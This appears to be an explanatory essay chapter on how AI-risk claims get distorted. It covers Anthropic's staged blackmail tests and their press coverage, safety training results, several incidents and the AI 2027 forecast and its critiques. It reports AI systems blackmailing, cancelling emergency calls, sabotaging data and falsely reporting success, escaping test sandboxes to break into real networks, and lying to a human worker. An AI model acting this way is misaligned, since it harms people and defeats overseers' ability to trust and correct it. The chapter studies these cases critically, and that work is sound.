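The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It sent threats in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5 percent of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. Both figures are far below 96 percent, so raising the question probably reduced blackmail by itself. The difference between the two groups counts against the view that the model was just playing along with an obvious test. But the researchers grouped the runs by Claude's own conclusions rather than assigning them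 at random, so whatever led the model towards blackmail in a particular run could also have led it to describe the situation as real.

In the most extreme scenario, Johnson was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen and a temperature of 67°C, and the model could cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. Claude Opus 4 cancelled it in 65 percent of runs and DeepSeek-R1 in 94 percent. The researchers describe the setting as "highly unrealistic" in the chart's caption. They left out any model that cancelled more than 1 percent of calls when the scenario gave it no motive to let Johnson die, so the remaining models probably did not cancel the calls through misuse of the controls.

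The study said that current systems "are generally not eager to cause harm" and that no such behaviour was known in real use. It also said the prompts might have had a "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the playwright's rule that a gun shown on stage should eventually go off. An email about an affair, placed next to one about a shutdown, looks like something the reader is supposed to use.

### From one scenario to AI in general

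How often an AI assistant blackmails people depends on how often it meets a situation like the one in the test:

overall rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Here s is the share of the model's tasks that resemble the scenario, a is the blackmail rate in those tasks, and b is the rate in all others. The test measured only a. Nobody has measured s, but suppose it is one in a million, a number invented for this example, and that b is zero. A 96 percent rate in the scenario then means about one case of blackmail per million tasks.

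Anthropic could therefore describe such extreme actions as "rare and difficult to elicit" in the same document that gave the figure of 84 percent. The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* quoted that description and explained that the model had been limited to two options, but its headline suggested that telling the model it would be removed was enough to cause blackmail. PC Gamer's headline said that Claude would resort to blackmail in 84 percent of rollouts, or test runs, and the article then told readers that the figure "requires context". People who read only the headlines would miss these qualifications.

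The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that Claude Opus 4 "blackmailed developers in 96% of scenarios when threatened with replacement", but the researchers had run one scenario 100 times. A reader of NDTV's version would reasonably conclude that Claude resorted to blackmail across a wide range of situations. Fortune (2025) likewise wrote that Claude had responded with blackmail "in most of the test scenarios", and described the behaviour as "typical across top models in the industry".

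Aengus Lynch, a researcher on the larger study, had made a similar leap. After the system card came out, he wrote on X, "We see blackmail across all frontier models", and added that this happened whatever goals the models had. The comment, as the BBC quoted it, didn't mention that the blackmail occurred in tests designed to produce it.

Other writers reported the test as a real incident. According to a photo caption in the AFP story *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators* (Urbain, 2025), Claude 4 had "lashed back by blackmailing an engineer". The full headline mentioned stress tests, but the caption didn't indicate that the engineer was fictional.

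The version that reached the US Congress was more careful, because it made clear that the blackmail happened in a test. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an account of a House hearing at which Representative Neal Dunn asked about a test scenario in which Claude "attempted to blackmail the chief engineer". Nobody in the system card is a chief engineer.

### The same test a year later

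A blackmail rate also applies only to a particular model at a particular time. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the 2025 results largely to gaps in safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in harmless behaviour had consisted of ordinary chats, in which the model had no tools such as email. In the test, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and drew on what its original training text, including science fiction, had taught it about how AI characters behave. In a related test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

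The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI turned down similar temptations. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised a person facing a dilemma, worked equally well even though it looked nothing like the tests.

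Two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, had trained on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero for blackmail, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios. Opus 4.5 scored 0 percent on the tests, and Kutasov and colleagues warned that this did not guarantee safety in all situations. Quoting that score as proof that Anthropic has solved the problem would be NDTV's mistake in the other direction.

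Some of the improvement may also depend on models recognizing the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that suppressed the patterns inside Sonnet 4.5 associated with being evaluated. The model's blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7 percent. Outside Anthropic, *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario while testing a method of prompting models to reason about ethics. The models mostly refused, or ran out of space while apparently refusing. The paper concludes that a real test would need harder, less well-known scenarios.

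Lynch and colleagues had meanwhile looked for new failures. In one test, set in a fictional AI laboratory, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment, secretly replaced its key data with zeros, and reported that the run had succeeded. It covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. Only one of the eleven other models tested did anything covert, in a single run. With so few runs, Gemini's underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34 to 74 percent. The researchers caution against using the figures to rank models, because they had searched for failures and adjusted the scenario against particular models, including Gemini.

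Their summary describes the cases as early warning signs and says they "are not real-world incidents". That October, Mark (2026) promised readers of the Investment Watch Blog "4 Real Cases of AI Blackmailing its Creators" in *'BLACKMAILING HUMANS'*, although the page's description says the behaviour occurred in "recent safety tests".

### Lessons from ape language research

The most thorough criticism of this kind of research came from within the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that works on AI safety. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) examined studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers don't want, and compared those studies with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

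Early attempts to teach chimpanzees sign language had seemed to succeed. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and its trainers. The videos showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs, mostly repetitions of "give", "orange", "me" and "eat". Terrace's more mundane explanation was that the animals signed more or less at random until they got what they wanted. The earlier researchers had never ruled this out.

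Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in research on scheming: it relies on striking anecdotes, lacks control conditions, has unclear theory, and attributes beliefs and desires to models without good grounds. In one study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions. The models did so, and the researchers warned governments about models hiding their abilities. The result fits the less alarming explanation that models follow instructions.

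Summerfield and colleagues object that the blackmail study's elaborate story, which invites bad behaviour, gives little evidence of how often models would behave badly elsewhere. This is right, and the study's authors had said much the same. Summerfield and colleagues write that the authors "admit" in supplementary materials that the story ruled out other ways of reaching the goal. But the authors had also said so in the announcement, and Anthropic had said it in the system card, directly after the blackmail rate.

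Some of the other criticisms apply less to this study. The researchers counted outcomes over 100 runs and had a control condition, in which models facing neither a threat nor a conflict of goals behaved harmlessly. Following instructions can't fully explain the results either, since models sometimes sent threats after the researchers had told them not to.

Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being likely to hurt anyone after the show. Kutasov and colleagues' later finding that Claude treated the prompt as a dramatic story supports the comparison. But the comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model playing a role, unlike an actor on stage, can send a threat to a real person if it has access to a real email account.

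Summerfield and colleagues also imagine a model that is told to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. They regard some tests of whether models resist shutdown as formally the same, although nobody would call a model a threat to humanity for wavering between desserts. The comparison is a good argument against tests that give a model two contradictory orders and report its hesitation, but it is weaker against the blackmail test, because no version of the dessert problem involves threatening somebody.

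The main defence of staged tests is that they are meant to find failures before deployment. Lynch and colleagues want developers to measure and correct such behaviour before they give agents more authority, and a contrived situation can be enough for that. Car makers crash cars into walls to find out whether the seat belts hold, and nobody treats the results as an estimate of how often cars crash. The 2025 study concluded that current safety training "does not reliably prevent" such behaviour, and a single clear failure can establish that.

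Summerfield and colleagues accept that scheming is possible and that anecdotes can reveal worst cases. They object that almost all the papers describe current models as if they already schemed, which encourages exaggerated press coverage. They also argue that a harmful ability is less worrying in a model that only follows instructions than in one inclined to misuse it. To find out which kind of model they have, researchers need to vary the situation systematically, as Kutasov and colleagues began to do a year later.

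### Who hired the worker

Summerfield and colleagues' complaint about anecdotes is strongest for an earlier story, in which GPT-4 hired a human to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. OpenAI's system card for the model described an attempt to get the puzzle solved by a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. GPT-4 claimed to be blind. The New York Times later used the story in an article titled *How Could AI Destroy Humanity?*

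The popular version leaves out most of what the humans did. According to Summerfield and colleagues, who draw on an account by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web for GPT-4, which couldn't do so itself. Nobody outside the test can check whether the researcher also hinted that it should lie, because the prompts and the full transcript are not public. The story is reasonable evidence that GPT-4 could tell a stranger a plausible lie, but it doesn't show that the model could have thought of the plan or carried it out alone.

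### When the effects were real

In June 2025, Lynch and colleagues wrote in their blackmail study that they knew of no comparable behaviour outside tests. By the following summer, they were citing a case. An AI agent running on OpenClaw, software that gives agents broad permissions, had proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting program. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him. Lynch and colleagues describe this as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision. The volunteer was a real person, but the agent didn't threaten to reveal a secret, so "blackmail" would be the wrong word.

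More serious incidents began inside tests. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized internet access three times and broken into the systems of three real organizations. According to a letter to the company from the Office of Representative Casar, the earliest case occurred in April and began in an outside evaluator's environment. In a similar case, an OpenAI model that was supposed to have no internet access reportedly escaped its test environment by exploiting a previously unknown security flaw, according to a second letter from the Office of Representative Casar (2026).

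These cases show that an event that begins in a test can still be an incident. All the models were taking part in tests, but the organizations they broke into were real, unlike Kyle Johnson's fictional employer. Objections to the blackmail study, such as that researchers closed off the harmless options or that the prompt read like a story, might help explain why a model attacked a real network, but they can't show that the attack didn't happen.

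Accounts of real incidents can still go beyond the evidence. The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) and a September press release from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026), both called the agents "rogue". The break-ins happened, and both companies announced them, but "rogue" suggests a motive. Establishing a motive would take evidence about the agents' instructions and what they recorded as they worked.

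In a smaller case from October 2026, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder, according to an AFP report quoted in Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026). It had been instructed never to create accounts, enter personal data or "submit anything destructive". The model may have failed to recognize a false tip as destructive, or it may have ignored the rule, but the police received the tip in either case.

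## The AI 2027 scenario and its date

*AI 2027* (2025) tells a month-by-month story in which AI overtakes human experts during 2027. Readers mistook that date for a firm prediction. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year for this, but thought it would probably happen later.

### The story and its supplements

The AI Futures Project, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027 online on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo's co-authors included the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander, who had defended using made-up statistics. Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

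The story follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, which uses its AI models to speed up its own research. By March 2027 it has an AI that programs better than its best engineers. Later that year its researchers find signs that a newer model, Agent-4, is secretly working against them, and a whistleblower tells the *New York Times*. The story then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing against a Chinese rival and AI wipes out humanity. In the other, it slows down and people stay in control.

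The reasoning behind the dates is in separate supplements. One of these, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), predicts when a company will first have a "superhuman coder", defined as an AI that does AI-related programming 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it per human research engineer on 5 percent of its computers.

### The most likely year and the median

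The most likely year, or mode, is the single year with the highest probability. The median is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The two can be years apart, as in this invented forecast:

| Year of arrival | Chance | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 16% | 24% |
| 2028 | 13% | 37% |
| 2029 | 10% | 47% |
| 2030 | 8% | 55% |
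| 2031 | 6% | 61% |
| Later or never | 39% | |

The most likely year is 2027, but the median is in 2030, and there is a 76 percent chance that the event won't happen by the end of 2027. Forecasts of new technology often have this lopsided shape, because an invention can't arrive before today but can be delayed for decades.

A storyline is less probable than its date, because other events have to happen too. Suppose the story needs five more events, each 80 percent likely if the previous ones have happened. The chance of all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so the chance of this story in 2027 would be about 5 percent.

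The supplement gave these medians for the superhuman coder. FutureSearch is a forecasting company whose staff Lifland and Jurkovic consulted.

| Forecaster | Overall median | 80 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Eli Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| FutureSearch | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

Kokotajlo's own median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo takes AGI to mean AI that matches top human experts at virtually every mental task.

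Alexander explained the mismatch on the day of publication, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project, but the team kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and because changing the story would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that there was about a one-in-five chance of things going at least that fast. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland also recalled that the story's pace was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing.

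### How the timeline model works

Lifland and Jurkovic built two models. The simpler one extends a trend found by METR, which measures AI systems by their "time horizon". A system with an 80 percent time horizon of one hour succeeds at 80 percent of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80 percent time horizon was 15 minutes.
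2. Choose the time horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose about 250 hours of work. Lifland chose ten working years, or 20,000 hours, because he thought METR's tasks were easier than real ones.
3. Count the doublings. Jurkovic's target is about 1,000 times the starting point, which takes ten doublings, and Lifland's takes a little over 16.
4. Set the first doubling at 4.5 months. METR had found about 7 months for 2019 to 2025, but 3.5 months since 2024.
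5. Decide whether the doublings speed up. Jurkovic gave a 40 percent chance, and Lifland 45 percent, that each would take 10 percent less time than the one before.
6. Add about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtract about one because companies have better models than they release.
7. Shorten the result to allow for AI helping with AI research along the way.

If the doublings speed up, n of them take

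months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

Ten doublings then take 29 months instead of 45, and Lifland's 16.3 doublings take 37 months instead of 73. The fifth step alone therefore roughly halves the time to reach Lifland's target. The forecasters ran the whole calculation thousands of times on a computer, drawing most of the inputs at random from ranges they had chosen, which produced a spread of dates.

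Lifland preferred the second model. It starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with automatic scoring. The forecasters then estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, separated such a system from a superhuman coder. Lifland's median estimates were 18 months for longer tasks, 3 for larger bodies of code, 6 for working without ready-made feedback, 1.4 for handling several projects at once, 1.7 for specialized skills, 6.9 for speed and cost, and 5.5 for anything he had overlooked. These add up to 42.5 months, while FutureSearch's estimates add up to about 75. Medians don't strictly add this way, but the difference helps explain why FutureSearch's dates were later. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch said it had pushed its overall forecast back by about another year because governments might intervene and companies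 might stumble or have other priorities.

### What titotal found in the code

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes on forums as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. It mainly criticised the assumption that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. In the formula above, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so any number of doublings takes less than 45 months in total, and the curve reaches any target within that time, however distant. A Reddit user had tried starting the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

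Lifland replied that anyone who starts from such a weak AI should also lower the probability that doublings are speeding up. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why the speed-up should be 10 percent. Lifland and Jurkovic gave most of their inputs a range but gave this one a single value, although it was among the most influential. One of their arguments for the speed-up was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. Titotal showed that the shorter delay would make recent progress look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

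Even the model's supposedly steady doublings sped up, because Lifland and Jurkovic assumed in every case that AI research assistants would speed up progress. The write-up also described fitting a curve to past RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. Titotal at first accused them of leaving these dates out of the write-up, then found the dates in a table and apologized.

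The most telling test compared two curves that fitted METR's 11 data points about equally well and allowed progress to accelerate. By 2030, one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of a few months. The data are too limited to show which curve is right, so the forecasters have to use their own judgment.

A graph that AI 2027's authors had shared widely made the forecast look better supported than it was. It showed a smooth curve through past AI systems, rising to a superhuman coder in early 2027. Alexander called it "AI 2027's prediction", and Kokotajlo remarked that a new AI system's score was consistent with it. But no version of the timeline model had produced the curve. Lifland told titotal that it was "meant to give a rough sense" of the forecast. According to the caption, each doubling got 15 percent easier, whereas the timeline model used 10 percent. The version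 in the story also left out the two oldest AI systems and gave the newest one a time horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15. When Lifland plotted simulated runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, he agreed that the graph didn't represent them. A new AI system's score matching the curve was therefore not evidence for the forecast.

Others thought titotal asked too much. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the substance of the critique but objected to its demand that every curve closely match past data. *The practical value of flawed models* accepted many of the flaws and still defended using such models. Titotal did not show that the dates were wrong or claim to know better ones. The critique ended with six curves that "fit the data" if you ignored some of the points, and their dates for the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.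 The critique did show that the AI 2027 dates depended more on the forecasters' judgment than the graphs and simulations suggested.

### The reply and the changes

Lifland replied under the critique on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo. He awarded titotal $500 for finding mistakes and promised to fix most of them. He still considered superhuman coders by 2027 "a serious possibility" and thought the model was the best available, and he challenged others to build a better one. He first wrote that the criticisms would not significantly move his median, then edited the reply to say that they plausibly would.

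He had already revised both models in May, after suggestions from another reader, Peter Johnson. His results also show how far apart a most likely year and a median can be:

| Lifland's model | Most likely year | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons, April 2025 | 2026 | August 2027 |
| Time horizons, May 2025 | 2027 | February 2029 |
| RE-Bench and gaps, April 2025 | 2027 | December 2028 |
| RE-Bench and gaps, May 2025 | 2027 or 2028 | March 2030 |

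The largest change came from allowing for diminishing returns to research.

In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a mistake in the code that modelled how much AI speeds up research. For example, if AI makes algorithms improve 1.1 times as fast now and 8.5 times as fast once superhuman coders exist, the extra speed grows from 0.1 to 7.5. The forecasters had meant to let this extra speed grow by equal ratios, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87, at the halfway point. The code instead applied equal ratios to the whole multiplier, which gives √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. The mistake had moved the forecast's median about nine months earlier. Lifland and Jurkovic also added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

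At the end of that month the group replaced the old models. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model, largely because its authors now expected less help from AI before then.

### "2027" in the news

The story attracted almost a million visitors within a few weeks. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio recommended it while cautioning that "nobody has a crystal ball". But the *New York Times* ran Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". Titotal wrote the critique partly because a video about the story had millions of views and some people were basing life decisions on the forecast.

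Someone who read only the story could easily have missed the difference between the most likely year and the median. The foreword to the PDF edition warned that "much of this is guesswork" but did not give anyone's median. On 22 November 2025, the AI Futures Project added a note to the story's opening page explaining that 2027 had been its authors' most likely year and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

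Six weeks later, newspapers reported the new model as a retreat. A Guardian article, reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". eWeek published *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) a day later. TechCentral.ie reported that the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "rather than in 2027", with superintelligence in 2034.

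The group answered on 27 January with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Journalists had compared the most likely year from an old forecast with new figures based on medians. In the invented forecast above, the same comparison would suggest a three-year delay, from 2027 to 2030, even if the forecaster hadn't changed any numbers. Several articles had also presented results based on Lifland's inputs as Kokotajlo's view.

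Kokotajlo and Lifland had changed their forecasts, though by less than the headlines implied. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. They also stressed that they "cannot confidently predict a specific year", and Kokotajlo published his forecast as probabilities spread over many years. They had been very uncertain from the start. Lifland's original range for the superhuman coder ran from 2026 to beyond 2050, so a shift of between three and four years in his AGI median was modest by comparison.

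The group accepted some of the blame because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely years. According to a comment on the forum copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the group contacted every publication concerned. Only one replied, and that publication denied making a mistake.

### Where the forecast stood in late 2026

In the next revision, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its entire staff of human software engineers, which is a slightly weaker milestone than the superhuman coder.

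That summer the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again and introduced a simpler calculation. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the extra speed (the amount above normal speed) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to programmers working 20 times as fast. The extra speed must grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the automated coder in spring 2028. Two other methods, based on company revenue and on time horizons, gave similar dates. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the forecasters chose the inputs for all three methods and acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously confirming what they already believed.

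They also compared the story with events and found that AI was progressing at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the pace it described. At 75 percent, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 percent, in early 2028. They counted the section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", as a success. The next section was less accurate, because China had not merged its AI companies' efforts into one national project as the story described. The largest numerical error was in public attention to AI, which had hardly risen in the survey they used.

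The authors' other forecasts have a good but imperfect record. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Thomas Larsen came 16th and Kokotajlo 41st out of 413 in a contest to predict AI progress in 2025. Both had expected faster progress on RE-Bench than occurred. Success in such contests is only partial evidence about the dates they predict for larger developments. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that people who agree about future test scores can disagree about how much the scores mean.

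AI 2027 has a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027. In December 2026 that date was still three months away, and no such coder had arrived. The forecast won't be refuted if March passes without one, because Lifland's revised models gave only about a 25 to 40 percent chance of one by the end of 2027. Nor would its arrival confirm the later events in the story. Anyone who took the January revision as proof that the forecast was wrong would have had to retract much of that claim by April.

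The summer update also added that the dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, a qualification that retellings could easily omit. Until then, the authors had not settled whether their dates allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down.

### Why tell a story with dates?

AI 2027 gives several reasons for telling a detailed story with dates. It says that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague", and that writing out a whole sequence of events made its authors notice questions they had missed. It compares the exercise to the American military's war games about Taiwan, which are useful even though no war would follow the script. Dates also let others judge years later who was right. They made it possible to calculate, in the summer grading, that AI was moving at 75 percent of the scenario's pace.

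But people had some reason to read AI 2027 as a prediction. The AI Futures Project called the story its "best guess" and wrote, "Our goal is predictive accuracy", on the same page that described it as one of many possible futures. Readers tended to overestimate how confident the group was, and the story's form encouraged this. Each added detail makes a story less probable but easier to picture, and a title with a single year can't show a range that runs past 2050.

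Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and knew that vaguer claims are more likely to be true. A team can probably publish a story like this without misleading people who read the supplements, which put the medians and ranges in a table near the top, but it is much harder to avoid misleading people who see only the title. *AI 2040: Plan A*, the group's follow-up essay from July 2026, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. The year in its title is a target, but someone who remembers the first title may well take it for the group's new forecast.

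## What the cases share and where they differ

*AI 2027* has its median dates in a supplement and a single year in its title, and many readers remembered only the year. In most of the other cases, the authors had also published the qualification that later went missing. The table compares the eight cases in ten rows, because two of the cases involve two separate claims each.

| Claim as people repeat it | Original | Lost qualification | Who dropped it | Did the author warn readers? | What correction did |
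|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An army's neural network detected the weather instead of tanks | Anecdote, perhaps from a question at a talk | It may never have happened | Authors of books and textbooks | Author unknown; many tellers added doubts | A database of AI incidents still lists the story |
| Humanity has a 0.1% chance of dying out each year | Assumption | Stern chose the number for a calculation | Oxford researchers, then journalists | Yes | The Atlantic changed its text; Fortune didn't |
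| Physicists put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million | Recollection in a magazine interview | It was a limit, not a result | Later writers, including AI researchers | No | Bethe's denial in the 1970s didn't stop it |
| Half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction | Survey | "Of those who answered"; "or disempowerment" | Campaigners, in a talk and essays | Yes, but partly in footnotes | A popular rebuttal added its own mistake |
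| A dollar for AI safety saves eight lives | Product of personal probabilities | Salamon had guessed the inputs | People in online discussions | Yes, but she also called the bargain robust | Few readers would find her forum comment |
| AI carries a one-in-ten existential risk | Personal probability | It could be three times higher or lower | Websites quoting Ord's table | Yes | Ord had nothing to correct |
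| AI tends to seek power | Theorem | It covers ideal agents in simplified worlds | The authors, in early versions; later writers | More fully in later versions | The paper now has the caveats, but its title doesn't |
| A drone killed its operator in a simulation | Thought experiment | Nobody ran the simulation | The officer who told the story | No | The denial came within days; one outlet still had the claim in 2026 |
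| Claude blackmails engineers | Staged test | The testers had closed off harmless options | Writers of headlines and captions | Yes, right after the figure | Anthropic had nothing to correct |
| AI will overtake experts in 2027 | Scenario | 2027 was the likeliest year, not the median | Readers and newspapers | Yes, in a supplement and a blog post | One publication replied, denying any mistake |

### Where the authors put their warnings

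Seven of the ten claims came with a warning from whoever first made them, so careless authors can't be the main explanation. But people could often copy the claim without the warning, or without seeing the warning at all. AI Impacts mentioned disempowerment only in the footnotes of its announcement, and Turner and colleagues put their caution about superintelligent agents in the conclusion.

Some authors also wrote the misleading short version themselves. The Oxford report on global catastrophes printed Stern's assumption in a full-page pull-quote, next to the comparison with car crashes. The power-seeking paper and *AI 2027* have titles that sound like predictions about real machines. The heading of Porter and Jick's letter on addiction was also misleading, because it didn't mention that the patients were in hospital.

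Readers can lose a qualification even when it appears right next to the claim. Anthropic explained directly after its 84 percent figure that the model had only two options, but headline writers still left this out. Qualifications can also be added over time. Tellers of the tank story have both added and dropped doubts for decades, and each major revision of the theorem paper stated its claims more cautiously.

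Corrections are also retellings, and several introduced new mistakes, such as The Atlantic's note on Stern's number and Singham's post about The Guardian's version of Compton's number. Sundin's mistake was more serious because his argument depended on the 4 percent response rate he gave for the AI Impacts survey.

### Remembering the claim and forgetting the doubt

During the Second World War, psychologists compared American soldiers who had watched an army propaganda film with soldiers who hadn't. The film had shifted viewers' opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. The psychologists called this delayed persuasion the sleeper effect. They suggested that people who distrust a message because of its source may later forget the source, or stop connecting it with the message, but still remember the arguments.

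The effect then proved "notoriously difficult to obtain or to replicate" (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988, *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*). *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 data sets. Participants typically read a page or two of argument along with a reason to distrust it, such as an unreliable source or a note that the conclusion was false. They gave their opinions straight away and again some weeks later. The changes below are in standard deviations.

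| What participants had read | Average change in agreement over time |
|---|---|
| A message with a reason to trust it | −0.21 |
| A message with a reason to distrust it | +0.08 |
| No message | +0.08 |

On average, people did not come to accept messages they had been right to distrust, since people who read nothing changed their views just as much. Agreement did rise when the reason for distrust came after the message and readers were able and motivated to think about the subject. The rise was about 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 60th percentile of the group. In the 11 data sets that recorded whether people remembered the reason for distrust, the rise was larger where fewer did.

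An interested reader who sees a correction after finishing an article is in much the same position as the participants in these experiments. But most of the participants were students, and the experimenters gave them a reason to reject the whole message. A qualification like "of those who answered" only limits a claim, and nobody knows whether readers forget such limits in the same way. Forgetting also can't explain why some writers left out a qualification they had in front of them. The Atlantic, for example, quoted only the second half of a sentence whose first half began with "if".

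### Believing what is familiar

The evidence that repetition raises belief is stronger. In a typical experiment, people read statements that few could check, such as obscure trivia. Later they rate the truth of some of these statements mixed with new ones, and tend to rate the repeated ones as truer. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 such studies with 31,184 participants. The average difference was 0.37 standard deviations after a correction for signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. For news headlines, the difference was 0.17.

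Paraphrasing a statement had at least as large an effect as repeating it word for word, although only 16 of the 366 results came from paraphrases. This matters for folk facts because each writer usually words them differently.

A general warning that some statements might be false made no clear difference to the effect of repetition. Attaching the doubt to the statement itself seems to work better. Ye and colleagues' *Supplementary Information* reports an effect of 0.01 with phrases such as "it is unlikely that", against 0.43 with no such cue, though the 0.01 comes from only ten results. "Suppose" and "in this model" may reduce the effect less, because they don't mark a statement as probably false.

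Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) found in experiments with 325 and 235 people that repeating a sentence raised belief in it much less when participants had first seen it as a question. If the tank story did begin with Fredkin's question to a speaker, whoever first retold it as an event also made it easier to believe.

*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* presents a formal model in which trusting familiar statements makes beliefs more accurate, provided that the source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes mistakes. The habit misleads people when they mistake copies of a claim for separate confirmations. Some of the articles that repeated Stern's number probably drew on The Atlantic's, so someone who read them all learned little more than someone who read one.

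### When a chatbot writes the summary

Many people now learn about research from chatbots. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries that ten AI models wrote of texts from leading science and medical journals. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as generalized if it described a whole category without saying how many or which members, used the present tense for a result, or recommended an action. One trial had found that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in certain young people with diabetes. One of the models, LLaMA 3.3, described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option".

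For DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, the rate of overgeneralization ranged from 26 to 73 percent. LLaMA had the highest figure because 93 of its 100 summaries had a generalized conclusion, compared with 20 of the 100 abstracts, a difference of 73. Summaries by GPT-3.5 and the Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. Telling models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion.

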